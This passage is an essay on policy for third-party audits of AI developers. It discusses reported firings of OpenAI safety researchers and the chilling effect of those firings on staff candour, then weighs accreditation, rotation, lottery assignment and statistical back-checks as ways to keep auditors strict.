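OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and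 denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also mentioned a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, without specifying it, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

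Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its first four embedded assessors, so that doesn't seem to have happened.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose five people at a company know about a serious fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it to the auditor. The auditor then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, that falls to 56%. Staff interviews that revealed no serious fault would then be much weaker evidence that none existed.

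Clear rules would reduce the problem. A contract could name the staff the auditor may question and state that they may answer any question within the audit's scope, so that employees don't have to guess what counts as a leak. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That channel helps someone who already knows something is wrong, but it does less for an auditor who needs a frank answer to a routine question.

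### Can accreditation and rotation keep auditors strict?

The evidence from Gujarat and the rating agencies suggests that private auditors tend to be lenient when their clients choose and pay them. Supporters of private AI auditing know this history and propose safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms that make it harder for clients to shop for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for accreditation, and for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke it. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their proposals would regulate their own employers but also increase demand for those employers' services.

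The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002 to decide who may audit American public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. At the time, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the requirement was not adopted.

Accreditation and rotation aren't enough, because Gujarat had both and its auditors were still lenient. Accreditation shows that an auditor knows how to take a measurement, but not that they will take it. Rotation ends a comfortable relationship with one client, but if clients choose their auditors, every auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because the next client wants a lenient auditor too.

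Rotation also wastes time when an auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. If a regulator assigned an AI auditor by lottery for three years, the developer couldn't replace a strict auditor after one bad report, and the auditor would have time to use what it had learned. The lottery needs a pool of qualified auditors, though, and for the most advanced models that pool is still small.

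Oversight of auditors looks more promising, provided someone repeats their audits. Gujarat's regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but its review of their reports was mostly a formality because it had stopped believing the reports.

A back-check of the request claim is easy. Suppose an auditor knowingly passes a model that fails on 1% of requests. Another 299 random requests would reveal a failure in 95% of cases, so if the regulator back-checks one audit in five, the auditor has a 19% chance of being caught. By the rule for deterring developers, the auditor then has to lose at least 4.3 times what it gains from being lenient. Losing its accreditation might well cost it that much, but perhaps not if one developer provides most of its income. There are so few large developers that a regulator could back-check every audit of this kind, and a loss of about a twentieth of the gain would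 then be enough to deter the auditor.

A failure in a back-check doesn't prove the auditor was dishonest. A good model with a failure rate of 0.1% would also produce at least one harmful answer in 26% of such checks. In Gujarat, the bonus formula averaged the differences over nine pollutants, which made it less sensitive to a single odd reading. An AI auditor with two or three clients provides far fewer comparisons, so the back-checker should also examine the original prompts and answers, which the auditor must keep.

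Back-checks of the ticket claim take longer, because a second person has to read the files. If the auditor read 55 tickets, rereading 11 of them would take 33 hours. If the auditor had wrongly passed five of the 55, those 11 would include at least one of the five about 69% of the time. The back-checker needs the same access as the auditor, which Illinois's audit rules don't provide for. A developer could grant that access by contract, and would have good reason to, because a later auditor could then give the developer's clean record more weight.
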